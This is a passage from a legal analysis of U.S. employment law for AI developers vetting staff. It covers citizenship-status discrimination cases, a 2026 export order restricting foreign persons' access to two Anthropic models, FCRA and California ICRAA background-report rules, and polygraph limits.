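ExxonMobil won a similar case. It withdrew an internship offer to Aldo De Leon Resendiz, a North Carolina student who also had DACA status, when it learned that he lacked permanent permission to work. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and other states, upheld the dismissal of his Section 1981 claim, according to Justia's *Aldo De Leon Resendiz v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2023).

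A "U.S. persons only" advertisement is more like the form on which Procter & Gamble asked directly about citizenship than ExxonMobil's rule, which was based on how long a person's work permission lasted. In California, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Rajaram* also points toward liability. A developer there would need a good reason for its rule, and export controls would rarely be one for a job working with model weights. Even where the technology is controlled, the applicant could argue that the developer never tried to get a license.

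Title VII is less of a threat if the developer applies the rule to everyone. Indians account for more than 70 percent of approved H-1B petitions, according to IANS's *H-1B job ads not inherently discriminatory, US Justice Department upholds ruling* (2026), so a ban on visa holders would fall heavily on them. An Indian engineer could argue that the rule discriminates by national origin in effect. The developer would answer, as the clothing maker did in *Espinoza*, that it employs many people of the same origin who have a different legal status.

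State and city law may be the larger obstacle to a precautionary U.S.-persons-only rule. Section 1324b permits such a rule, but California and New York City both restrict selection by immigration status, which makes the rule hard to defend in San Francisco or Manhattan.

### Enforcement since 2025

The department still enforces Section 1324b, but since 2025 it has concentrated on employers that prefer visa holders to Americans. That year it relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative. In the first settlement, a company called Epik agreed to pay $71,916. When the department announced the settlement, Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, called the initiative's work "a top priority." In April 2026 the staffing company Compunnel agreed to pay $313,420, including $58,000 to one rejected programmer, over job advertisements that the department said favored people with H-1B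 and other temporary visas.

In the thirteenth settlement, the AI developer OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed in August 2026 to pay $3.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. The case concerned PERM, the process that requires employers to look for qualified Americans before sponsoring a worker for a green card. The department found that OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, made applicants apply by mail and advertised on late-night radio. OpenAI denied the allegations. Fewer than ten positions were at issue, so the companies paid more than $320,000 for each, nearly ninety times the rate in the Clifford Chance settlement.

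The department has continued to pursue employers since then. In October it announced a $5 million settlement with the grocery company Instacart over PERM recruitment, and the data company Cloudera accepted a two-year ban from the program, IANS reports.

An August 2026 ruling may limit cases built on advertisements. An OCAHO judge dismissed a complaint by the group US Tech Workers against Boston Consulting Group, which took part in a jobs board for H-1B holders. The judge held that a discriminatory advertisement is not a violation in itself, although it can be evidence in a case about recruitment, rejection or dismissal. Thirteen House Republicans asked Attorney General Todd Blanche to review the decision, which he could do under the rule the department issued during the SpaceX litigation, but he let the 60-day deadline pass. The ruling would probably not have protected SpaceX, because the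 department also alleged that its recruiters rejected applicants. But it would help a developer that published a badly worded advertisement and rejected nobody.

Export-control cases continue on a smaller scale. The Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* lists investigations that ended with a promise to improve, without a civil penalty. In March 2026 a Miami manufacturer agreed to correct incomplete descriptions of who counts as a U.S. person and which documents prove it. Two months later the department closed a case against a property manager that had rejected an asylee's immigration record when checking his permission to work. The company offered him his job back and paid him $30,000. The department still protects asylees, although a developer that excluded them would probably now face a milder response than SpaceX did. The department is even less likely to object to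 a rule that excludes visa holders, but a later administration could change its priorities without a change in the law.

### Private charges

Workers can bring cases that the department chooses not to pursue. Temitope Ogunrinu, the lawyer in the Arnold & Porter case, took her own complaint to OCAHO even though the department had settled with both employers. The OpenAI agreement, which the department published, also preserves every individual's right to file a charge. Such charges prompted four of the five investigations that the agreement resolved.

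Workers who win can recover little. Ogunrinu proved discrimination but received no back pay, because she had earned $2,989 elsewhere while the best-paid lawyer on the project earned $2,209. The judge fined each employer $2,000, payable to the government. A winning worker can recover attorney's fees only if the employer's argument had no reasonable foundation in law and fact. An employer with SpaceX's resources could also repeat SpaceX's constitutional challenge, and courts have not settled whether the Attorney General's new power of review fixes the defect.

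An applicant with a claim under Section 1981 may therefore prefer to go straight to federal court, as Rodriguez did against Procter & Gamble.

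## The 2026 order barring foreign persons from two Anthropic models

In June 2026, Anthropic received an export order that required a government license before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use its two newest and most powerful models. The order therefore restricted part of Anthropic's staff, whereas the export rules SpaceX blamed for its hiring restriction did not require one. The order lasted 18 days and no court ruled on it, so its effect on employment law must be inferred from the statutes.

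### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a limited group of customers could use it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

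On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required a license for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to foreign staff in San Francisco as well as users abroad. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

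Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for every customer. It announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

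A second letter, on June 26, lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign national employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, an Anthropic engineer on an H-1B visa could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the public model. This makes more sense if the department mainly wanted to know who the users were than if the danger came from the model itself.

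Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls by letter on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

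### The legal grounds and the objections

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, broader than any before it. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a license for something the general rules may leave unrestricted. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

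Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

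The first ground fits a worldwide ban poorly. A British researcher in San Francisco has no obvious connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but the letter covered her along with everyone else who lacked U.S.-person status. For the second ground, the statute requires an interagency and public notice process to identify an emerging technology. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that process. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that license applications do. That does not settle whether the department should have followed the separate process for emerging technologies.

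Lawyers also questioned whether a model is controlled technology. Technology under the EAR has to relate to some item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some model outputs might qualify, such as instructions that help someone build controlled hacking tools. But the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them.

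The objection about remote access may be stronger. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the weights or code.

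The department could reply that foreign companies can train rival models on large numbers of such answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to object code, which the EAR exclude from the deemed-export rule even though people can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chat window one.

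These objections are weaker for some employees than for others. An engineer who only queries Fable 5 is in much the same position as a customer. The objections are less useful to an engineer who can copy the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case for export control, though even that is unsettled. Because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers and would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff. A better-drafted order could therefore be harder for those employees to challenge.

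### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use the model.

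Such suits are hard to win because the Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually review federal agencies' decisions. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, and arguing that the decision was unreasonable is not enough.

The court never ruled on these questions, because Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated. The department's theory that access to a model is an export and its power to send the same letter again therefore remain untested.

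### Foreign persons and foreign nationals

Lutnick's letter restricted any "foreign person", but Anthropic's statement described the order as covering any "foreign national". The EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes all U.S. persons, whereas "foreign national" ordinarily means anyone who is not a citizen. An employer that followed the press coverage instead of the letter could have barred people the order did not cover.

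| Employee in the United States | Under "foreign person" | Under "foreign national", read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen born in China | May use the models | May use the models |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | May use the models | Barred |
| Iranian citizen with asylum | May use the models | Barred |
| Asylum applicant with a work permit | Barred | Barred |
| British citizen on an H-1B visa | Barred | Barred |

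Suppose 300 people at a developer work with a restricted model: 180 citizens, 50 green card holders, ten refugees or asylees, and 60 people on visas. The letter's wording bars only the 60 on visas, while the looser term bars all 120 noncitizens. The order would not excuse the developer for excluding the green card holders, refugees and asylees. Those already on staff might have no claim under Section 1324b over access to a project, but they could still sue under Section 1981.

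The June 26 letter itself used the looser phrase "foreign national employees." This did no harm because the letter granted an exemption, which green-card holders did not need since the first letter had never restricted them. If a future letter used the same phrase to impose a restriction, an employer would be unsure whether to exclude its permanent residents.

The letter may have been broader than Anthropic's description, because it covered exports to any destination as well as releases to foreign persons. If remote access counts as an export, an American employee at an overseas office could also have needed a license.

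### The exception in immigration law

Section 1324b lets an employer discriminate by citizenship status when it must do so "in order to comply with law, regulation, or executive order". Anthropic had little need of this exception in June. As Covington notes, the EAR take part of their definition of a U.S. person from Section 1324b, so everyone whom the section protects from citizenship-status discrimination is also a U.S. person. An employer that applied the letter correctly would not have restricted any of them.

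The exception would matter if a later order restricted all noncitizens. Although a letter to one company is not a statute, a regulation or an executive order, Section 744.22(b) is a regulation, and it requires a license once BIS has informed the company. A developer that withheld the model would be complying with that regulation, which is probably enough for the exception to apply. A phone call asking a company to keep foreign staff away from a model would not be enough, because the company could lawfully decline.

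Even then, a developer that rejected a permanent resident for a job on a restricted model without applying for a license would struggle to show that the order required the rejection, because the June letter allowed Anthropic to apply for licenses. Some government contracts similarly let noncitizens work on them after an extra check.

A court might also decide later that the department had no power to issue the order. The employer would then have discriminated to comply with an order that was not legally binding, and could not rely on its good faith. A judge would probably be reluctant to penalize a company for obeying an order under threat of prosecution, but the statute does not expressly protect the company.

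### Title VII's national security exception

The letter fits Title VII's national security exception less well, though Anthropic could have argued that the letter concerned national security and rested on a statute, as the exception requires.

But the exception covers security requirements for a position or workplace, and the letter restricted two models. A single letter to one company is also unlikely to count as the kind of program the exception requires. Anthropic had the duty to obtain a license, so its employees had no requirement of their own to meet. A security clearance is different because the government assesses the individual employee.

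Anthropic would rarely have needed this exception either, because Title VII does not forbid discrimination by alienage alone and the letter treated foreign persons from every country alike. The company would have had a problem if it had applied for licenses for its British and Canadian staff but not for its Chinese staff, because it would have made that distinction itself. If it had applied for all of them and BIS had refused licenses only for the Chinese staff, it could have answered that the government made the distinction.

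### What the order required of an employer

The order required Anthropic to withhold two models from people without a license. It did not require the company to dismiss anyone, stop hiring visa holders, or deny them access to other models.

On June 12, Anthropic would have had to end Fable 5 access for an engineer on an H-1B visa whose whole job was testing that model. If she sued under Section 1981, Anthropic could reply that another federal law required it to do so. It could have moved her to testing Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. If it had no other work for her, Labor Department rules would still have required it to keep paying her.

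Dismissing her would have been much harder to defend. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If Anthropic had dismissed her on June 12, the 60 days would have ended on August 11, six weeks after the order ended. She could have pointed out that the company had neither applied for a license nor waited to see whether the restriction would last.

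The same reasoning applies to applicants. A developer under such an order could offer a job to a visa holder and start the person on work the order doesn't restrict. The developer would have to take the order into account in the export certification on the H-1B petition.

The defense also lasts only as long as the order. If a developer had kept its foreign staff away from Fable 5 until September in case the department reimposed the order, the restriction after June 30 would have been the developer's own decision. An H-1B worker could then have sued under Section 1981, and the developer could no longer have cited the letter as a defense.

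Many of Anthropic's customers had a related problem because they also employ foreign persons. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which foreign nationals could reach the models, including through coding tools and automated agents that call a model in the background. This is sensible for export compliance, but a customer that asked only its foreign-looking staff for documents would have risked a discrimination claim. A customer could have avoided checking nationality by switching all its staff to another model, as Anthropic did with its customers.

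### The proposal to bar foreign employees from frontier models

Before the June letter, administration officials floated a much wider restriction that would have barred foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry pushback kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that the president signed on June 2. Just Security attributes this account to The Information, a technology news site. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relies on The Information, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff after the letter that the company had argued forcefully for being able to hire the best people from anywhere.

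These accounts do not make clear whether officials meant foreign persons, as the export rules define them, or all noncitizens. A bar on foreign persons would exclude visa holders and largely avoid conflict with Section 1324b. A bar on all noncitizens would also exclude permanent residents, refugees and asylees, so developers would have to rely on the exception for discrimination required by law.

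Whether the bar was compulsory would matter just as much. The June 2 order set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. If it had encouraged developers to exclude foreign staff, a company that agreed would have had no legal requirement to cite, and its employees could have sued. Developers would have liked a binding rule less, but it would have protected them better against such suits.

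Applying the June restriction to every leading developer could also make frontier models unprofitable or even illegal to build, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, which observed that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals. The risk of illegality seems overstated, since the government can grant licenses and exempted Anthropic's own staff for Mythos 5 within two weeks. Rozenshtein's concern is that a restriction like this can lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the flaw that worried the government.

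### Developments since July 2026

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework (S&P Global, 2026). A developer might respond by restricting its foreign staff before anyone orders it to, but such a warning does not require the restriction, and neither exception would cover the decision.

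BIS does not publish such letters, so it is difficult to establish whether the department has sent similar ones since. The House members asked in June whether other developers had received one. The published rules, by contrast, have loosened, and model weights were removed from the Commerce Control List in November. In a presidential memorandum issued a week before the June 12 letter, the administration also offered to help companies vet their employees.

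## Background reports under federal and California law

A developer that wants to know about a candidate's debts or foreign business ties can investigate them itself or pay a firm to do it. The FCRA and its stricter Californian counterpart, ICRAA, mainly regulate reports that employers buy. Both laws let a developer commission a detailed report on someone's life, but the developer must normally tell the person first, get written permission and, in many cases, give them the report.

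### When a security check becomes a consumer report

The FCRA's definitions are broader than the term "consumer report" suggests. A consumer report is any communication from a consumer reporting agency about a person's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living that someone will use for certain decisions, including employment decisions. A dossier on an engineer's business partners could easily qualify. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others, whether for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis. "Employment purposes" include promotion, reassignment and retention, so the FCRA also covers a check on a current engineer who is about to join a team that handles model weights.

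An investigative consumer report is a consumer report that draws on interviews with a person's neighbors, friends, associates or other acquaintances about the person's character or way of life. Government investigators conduct the same kind of interview for security clearances.

Suppose a developer is considering an engineer who once ran a company in Shenzhen. If it pays a corporate-intelligence firm to search court records and business registries and write up the results, the firm's report is a consumer report. If the firm also asks the engineer's former colleagues about his character, the report is an investigative consumer report. If the developer's own security staff do the same work, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) does not apply. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment law, confirms that the FCRA covers only employers that use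 an agency.

Some cases are less clear. Even an in-house investigator is probably using a consumer report if they buy a ready-made file on the engineer from a background-data company. A retired detective who takes on a single investigation may not do this work "regularly" enough to be a consumer reporting agency.

The FCRA also exempts recruiters who interview a candidate's references while trying to place the candidate in a job, provided the candidate consents and can learn the substance of the interviews on request. A headhunter's calls about a researcher may therefore be exempt from the ordinary rules. A security firm that does not recruit could not use this exemption.

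### The FCRA sequence

A developer that hires an outside firm has to follow these steps, most of which are in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*:

1. **Disclosure.** The developer tells the candidate in writing that it may obtain a consumer report. The document must consist "solely of the disclosure".
2. **Authorization.** The candidate gives written permission, which may be on the same document.
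3. **Certification.** The developer certifies to the agency that it has done both, will follow the later steps, and will not use the report to violate equal-employment laws.
4. **Notice of interviews.** For an investigative report, the developer must send a further notice within three days of requesting it. The candidate can then ask for a full account of the inquiry's nature and scope, which the developer generally has five days to provide.
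5. **Notice before adverse action.** Before it rejects the candidate even partly because of the report, the developer provides a copy and a written description of the candidate's rights.
6. **Final notice.** After the decision, the developer identifies the agency, explains that the agency did not make the decision, and tells the candidate about the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors.

The FCRA does not specify how long the developer must wait between the fifth and sixth steps. Employers commonly allow about five business days. The candidate can use that time to point out a mistake, but the developer does not have to accept the explanation.

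Adverse action includes any employment decision that harms a current or prospective employee. If a report leads a developer to deny an engineer access to its model weights, she is probably entitled to both notices even if she keeps her job and salary. Section 1324b would usually not cover that decision.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports* also bars the agency from making an inquiry for an employer that equal-employment law would forbid the employer to make, so a developer cannot avoid Title VII by paying someone else to ask its questions. If an acquaintance says something damaging in an interview, the agency must try to confirm it with another source who has direct and independent knowledge, unless the acquaintance is the best possible source. For example, the agency would need such confirmation before reporting a former colleague's rumor that an engineer secretly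 works for a foreign university.

### Old information and the salary exception

The U.S. Code normally bars consumer reporting agencies from reporting bankruptcies after ten years or most other adverse information after seven. The seven-year limit covers paid tax liens and debts sent for collection. It also covers arrests and civil suits, unless the statute of limitations runs longer. The Code sets no time limit on reporting criminal convictions.

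These limits do not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more a year, so few AI researchers benefit from them. Congress raised the threshold from $20,000 to $75,000 in 1996 and has not changed it since. An agency may therefore report a 15-year-old bankruptcy when it checks a research engineer who will earn $400,000, but must omit it when it checks a cafeteria worker who will earn $50,000 at the same company.

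### Suspected misconduct

The ordinary sequence works poorly for investigating a suspected thief, because the employer would have to warn the suspect and ask permission. This was a problem after 1999, when Federal Trade Commission staff, in a letter known as the Vail letter, treated outside firms' reports on workplace harassment as investigative consumer reports. FindLaw's *Investigating Employee Wrongdoing and Workplace Misconduct* explains that employers then had to give the accused an unedited copy before acting on the report. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says this could expose victims and witnesses.

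In 2003, Congress created an exemption for reports to an employer about suspected misconduct related to employment, or about compliance with laws or the employer's existing written policies. The investigation must not concern creditworthiness, and the employer may share the report only with a few recipients, such as government agencies. The employer does not have to give the employee advance notice or get consent. If it dismisses or otherwise penalizes the employee based on the report, it must give the employee a summary but can withhold the sources.

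Google could therefore have hired an outside investigator when it noticed Linwei Ding's uploads, without first asking for his permission.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers routine checks on existing staff. A developer could adopt a written policy that employees must report outside jobs and foreign business interests, then pay a firm to check everyone's compliance. The exemption's wording seems broad enough to cover this, but a court might still resist that reading because it would let an employer avoid most of the FCRA for its whole workforce just by writing a policy. The exemption fits applicants even less well, because they are not yet subject to the employer's policies.

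### The national security exception

The FCRA's national security exception applies only to U.S. government agencies and departments. An agency may act on a report without first giving the person a copy if its head, or a senior official with delegated authority, makes a written finding. The finding must state that the report is relevant to a national security investigation and that there is reason to believe early disclosure would cause a specified harm, such as compromising classified information or seriously jeopardizing the investigation.

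A private developer cannot use this exception, however valuable its model weights are. It would also fit most AI work poorly, because it covers only inquiries into a person's access to classified information or the loss of such information. Even a government agency must give the person the report when the investigation ends, with any classified parts removed.

### Syed v. M-I and class liability

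An employer that negligently breaks the FCRA owes the person any actual losses and attorney's fees. For a willful violation, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* also allows punitive damages, and it lets someone who cannot prove a loss recover between $100 and $1,000. The person must sue within two years of discovering the violation and no more than five years after it happened. These sums are small for one applicant, but they can add up because a company usually gives every applicant the same form.

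Sarmad Syed applied for a job at M-I in 2011 and signed a form headed "Pre-employment Disclosure Release". It disclosed that M-I might collect his credit history and other information, and his signature authorized the report. The form also released M-I and its screening firm from liability. Syed later learned from his personnel file that M-I had obtained a report on him. In 2014 he filed a proposed class action for everyone whose report M-I had obtained with a defective disclosure during the two-year limitation period.

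In *Syed v. M-I, LLC* (2017), the Ninth Circuit revived a case that the trial court had dismissed. M-I argued that "solely" could not be read literally, since the statute itself allows an authorization on the same page. The court replied that Congress had made one express exception and that it had no reason to infer another. M-I also argued that a waiver is a kind of authorization, but Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that an authorization grants something, while a waiver gives something up.

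The court then held that the violation was willful as a matter of law. No federal appeals court had considered the question before, but the judges thought the statute's wording so clear that M-I had recklessly disregarded its duty, whatever it actually believed. Syed needed the finding of willfulness because he claimed no actual losses. If a developer had used such a form for 4,000 applicants, the statutory damages alone would total between $400,000 and $4 million.

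In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that adding disclosures required by other states to the federal form also violated the FCRA. A California developer should therefore keep its federal and state disclosures on separate documents. According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the developer can hand them over with other hiring papers as long as each disclosure is a separate document.

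Large class actions have since become harder to bring. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member must have suffered concrete harm to recover damages in federal court. In *Syed*, the judges inferred harm because Syed had apparently not realized what he was authorizing. An AI developer could argue that most of its applicants expected a background check and would have signed a correct form too. This argument would be fairly strong for a job guarding model weights.

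### What ICRAA adds

The California Civil Code treats a report as investigative if it contains information on a person's character or mode of living "obtained through any means", apart from certain credit information. A dossier that a firm compiles entirely from databases, without interviews, therefore falls under ICRAA.

| | FCRA | ICRAA |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative report | Draws on interviews | Uses information from almost any source |
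| Contents of the first disclosure | The employer may obtain a report | Also names the agency and describes the purpose, nature and scope of the inquiry |
| Copy of the report | Before adverse action | On request, whatever the decision |
| Convictions | No time limit | Generally seven years |
| Salary exception to time limits | $75,000 or more | None |
| Misconduct exemption | Suspected misconduct, or compliance with laws and written policies | Suspected wrongdoing or misconduct only |
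| Damages without proof of loss | $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation | $10,000, except in class actions |

The right to a copy of the report matters most for counterintelligence. According to FindLaw's text, the statute requires the employer to provide a box that the candidate can check to request a copy. The employer must then send it within three business days of receiving the report, whether or not it has made a decision, so candidates who are hired can read the report too.

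The disclosure must also give the agency's website or telephone number, where the candidate can learn about its privacy practices, including whether it will send personal data outside the United States. This could matter to a refugee who does not want an investigator asking about her in the country she fled.

Proskauer's *Kemp v. Superior Court* (2023) describes an applicant who lost a job offer in 2020 after an agency reported a conviction from 2011. The FCRA allowed the report, but the applicant sued under California's seven-year limit on reporting convictions, and an appeals court let the claim proceed. The California Civil Code waives its seven-year limits only when a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for older records, so a developer's own security policy would not qualify.

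ICRAA also makes repeated vetting more cumbersome. According to the findings in a 2019 bill (California Legislature, 2019), federal law lets an employer obtain permission once for reports throughout a person's employment, whereas California's rules operate "somewhat differently". Legislators later rewrote the bill to address another subject. Because the California disclosure must identify the agency and describe the particular inquiry, a developer that re-checks its staff every year would be safer giving them a new form each time. A written policy would not remove this need, since California's misconduct exemption applies only when the employer actually suspects misconduct.

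ICRAA's damages are also much higher. An employer that violates any requirement, even by accident, owes the greater of the person's actual losses or $10,000, plus attorney's fees, under the California Civil Code's *Article 4. Remedies* (2010). A court can add punitive damages if the violation was grossly negligent or willful. There is little case law on whether the $10,000 applies to each report or to each violation, according to Seyfarth.

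The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions, but an employer whose arbitration agreements forbid class actions may not benefit from that exception. If 200 applicants each brought a separate claim over the same form, the minimum would total $2 million before fees.

The California Supreme Court held in *Connor v. First Student, Inc.* (2018), a case about background checks on school-bus drivers, that ICRAA is enforceable even though it overlaps with another California statute on credit reports. Employers had argued that the overlap made ICRAA too vague to enforce. Seyfarth notes that an employer may have to comply with both statutes for the same report.

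### Searches by a developer's own staff

A developer that investigates people itself avoids most of these duties. In California, however, if its staff obtain public records about someone's character or way of life for employment purposes, they must give the person a copy within seven days. Under the definition that FindLaw reproduces, public records are only those that document an arrest, indictment, conviction, civil court case, tax lien or unpaid judgment.

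Suppose the developer's analyst finds a lawsuit against an engineer in Santa Clara County, and then finds his name in a Shanghai business registry as the director of an AI company. The analyst must send him the court record but not the registry entry. Nor does this rule apply to notes from a call to a former manager. (Other laws limit what the analyst may do with criminal, credit and social media information.)

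The engineer can waive his right to a copy of the court record by checking a box on a form, and the developer can delay giving him the copy during a misconduct investigation. But if the developer rejects or demotes him because of the record, it must give him a copy even if he waived the right.

### The call to override ICRAA

In April 2026 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons, the former CIA officer, asked Congress to override ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence". The government normally uses that phrase for companies seeking classified contracts. Lyons argued that ICRAA effectively prevents such checks, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

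Giving candidates access to their background reports can help foreign intelligence services avoid detection. An outside firm might discover that a candidate's former employer shares an address with a front company for a foreign intelligence service. If the candidate works for that service, she could request the report and pass it on within days. The service would learn what had exposed the front company and take more care with the next applicant. Congress recognized a related concern in 2003, when it let employers withhold the sources of misconduct reports.

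But Lyons overstates the effect of the statute. Under ICRAA, a developer can still fully investigate a candidate's foreign ties if it is willing to show the candidate the findings. It can also buy facts from an outside firm and have its own staff assess them. The candidate could then see the registry entries the firm found, but would have no right under ICRAA to see the staff's assessment, because it did not come from an agency.

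When a candidate inspects an agency's file, the California Civil Code lets the agency withhold sources it used only for the report, but not public records or commercial databases. The candidate might still guess which colleague talked, and could seek the names in a lawsuit.

The largest developers can do much of this work in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI already employ counterintelligence staff, who can search foreign registries without producing a consumer report. Lyons's complaint is stronger for a startup with 15 employees, which may have valuable model weights but nobody who can read a Chinese corporate filing.

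Overriding ICRAA alone would also not achieve what Lyons wants, because the FCRA would still require a developer to give a candidate a copy of her report before rejecting her based on it. The override would mainly keep reports from people the company decides to hire. To keep a suspected spy from seeing her report, Congress would have to amend the FCRA as well.

Disclosure also protects people from errors. The Ninth Circuit recounts in *Syed* that when Congress strengthened the FCRA in 1996, it recognized that agencies were reporting a significant amount of inaccurate information. Checks across languages are especially prone to mistaken identity. Different Chinese names can look identical in the Roman alphabet, and a great many people share the most common names. If a firm finds a Wei Zhang at a Chinese military institute, a candidate with that name may be able to show quickly that the characters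 or the birth date do not match. If she never sees the report, she loses the job and the developer loses a researcher because of a mistake that neither discovers.

A false accusation can do the same damage, for instance if a former business partner with a grudge tells an investigator that the candidate works for a foreign government. Secrecy would also make discrimination harder to detect, because a rejected candidate could not see that the firm had counted her birthplace against her.

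### A narrower override

Khawam and Schnabel propose a more limited change in Just Security. They agree that ICRAA complicates security vetting, but would have Congress override only the relevant procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. Everyone else, including recruiters and office managers at the same developer, would keep the existing protections.

Neither proposal included draft legislation, and Khawam and Schnabel do not specify which procedures they would remove. Their own vetting scheme reserves the most rigorous scrutiny for people who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards. Starting with those roles would be sensible, because few people hold them and those people could do unusually great harm.

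Even for these roles, Congress could keep the disclosure and authorization requirements, because asking permission reveals little to a candidate who already expects an investigation. Giving the candidate a copy of the report is more difficult, but existing federal law offers two models. Agencies must provide a delayed, redacted copy after a national security investigation, and employers provide a summary without sources after a misconduct investigation. Either would give an innocent candidate some chance to correct a mistake. But as with Lyons's proposal, Congress would have to change the FCRA to let a developer withhold the full report from a candidate it rejects.

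Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that the government could reduce the conflict without overriding state law by keeping the sensitive information and sending the developer only a recommendation about access.

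## Limits on what an employer may ask, test or monitor

A developer can avoid most of the rules on outside reports by using its own investigators, but other laws restrict the subjects they may look into. Those restrictions usually still apply if the developer hires someone else to ask. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on disability also says that an employer may not ask an applicant's friends or former employers anything it could not ask the applicant.

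### Polygraphs

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*. The act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty. Software that rates an applicant's truthfulness from the sound of her voice would probably count, but a written honesty test would not.

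An employer can also break this law by asking about the results of any lie detector test. J. J. Keller's *§801.42 Civil money penalties* (2026) reproduces a regulation that lists such questions among the violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $26,262. AI developers recruit from the CIA, which gives its staff polygraphs, so an interviewer who asks a former officer whether she passed her last polygraph is probably breaking the law. Congress also barred workers from waiving their rights under the act by contract, so a consent clause in an offer letter would not protect the employer.

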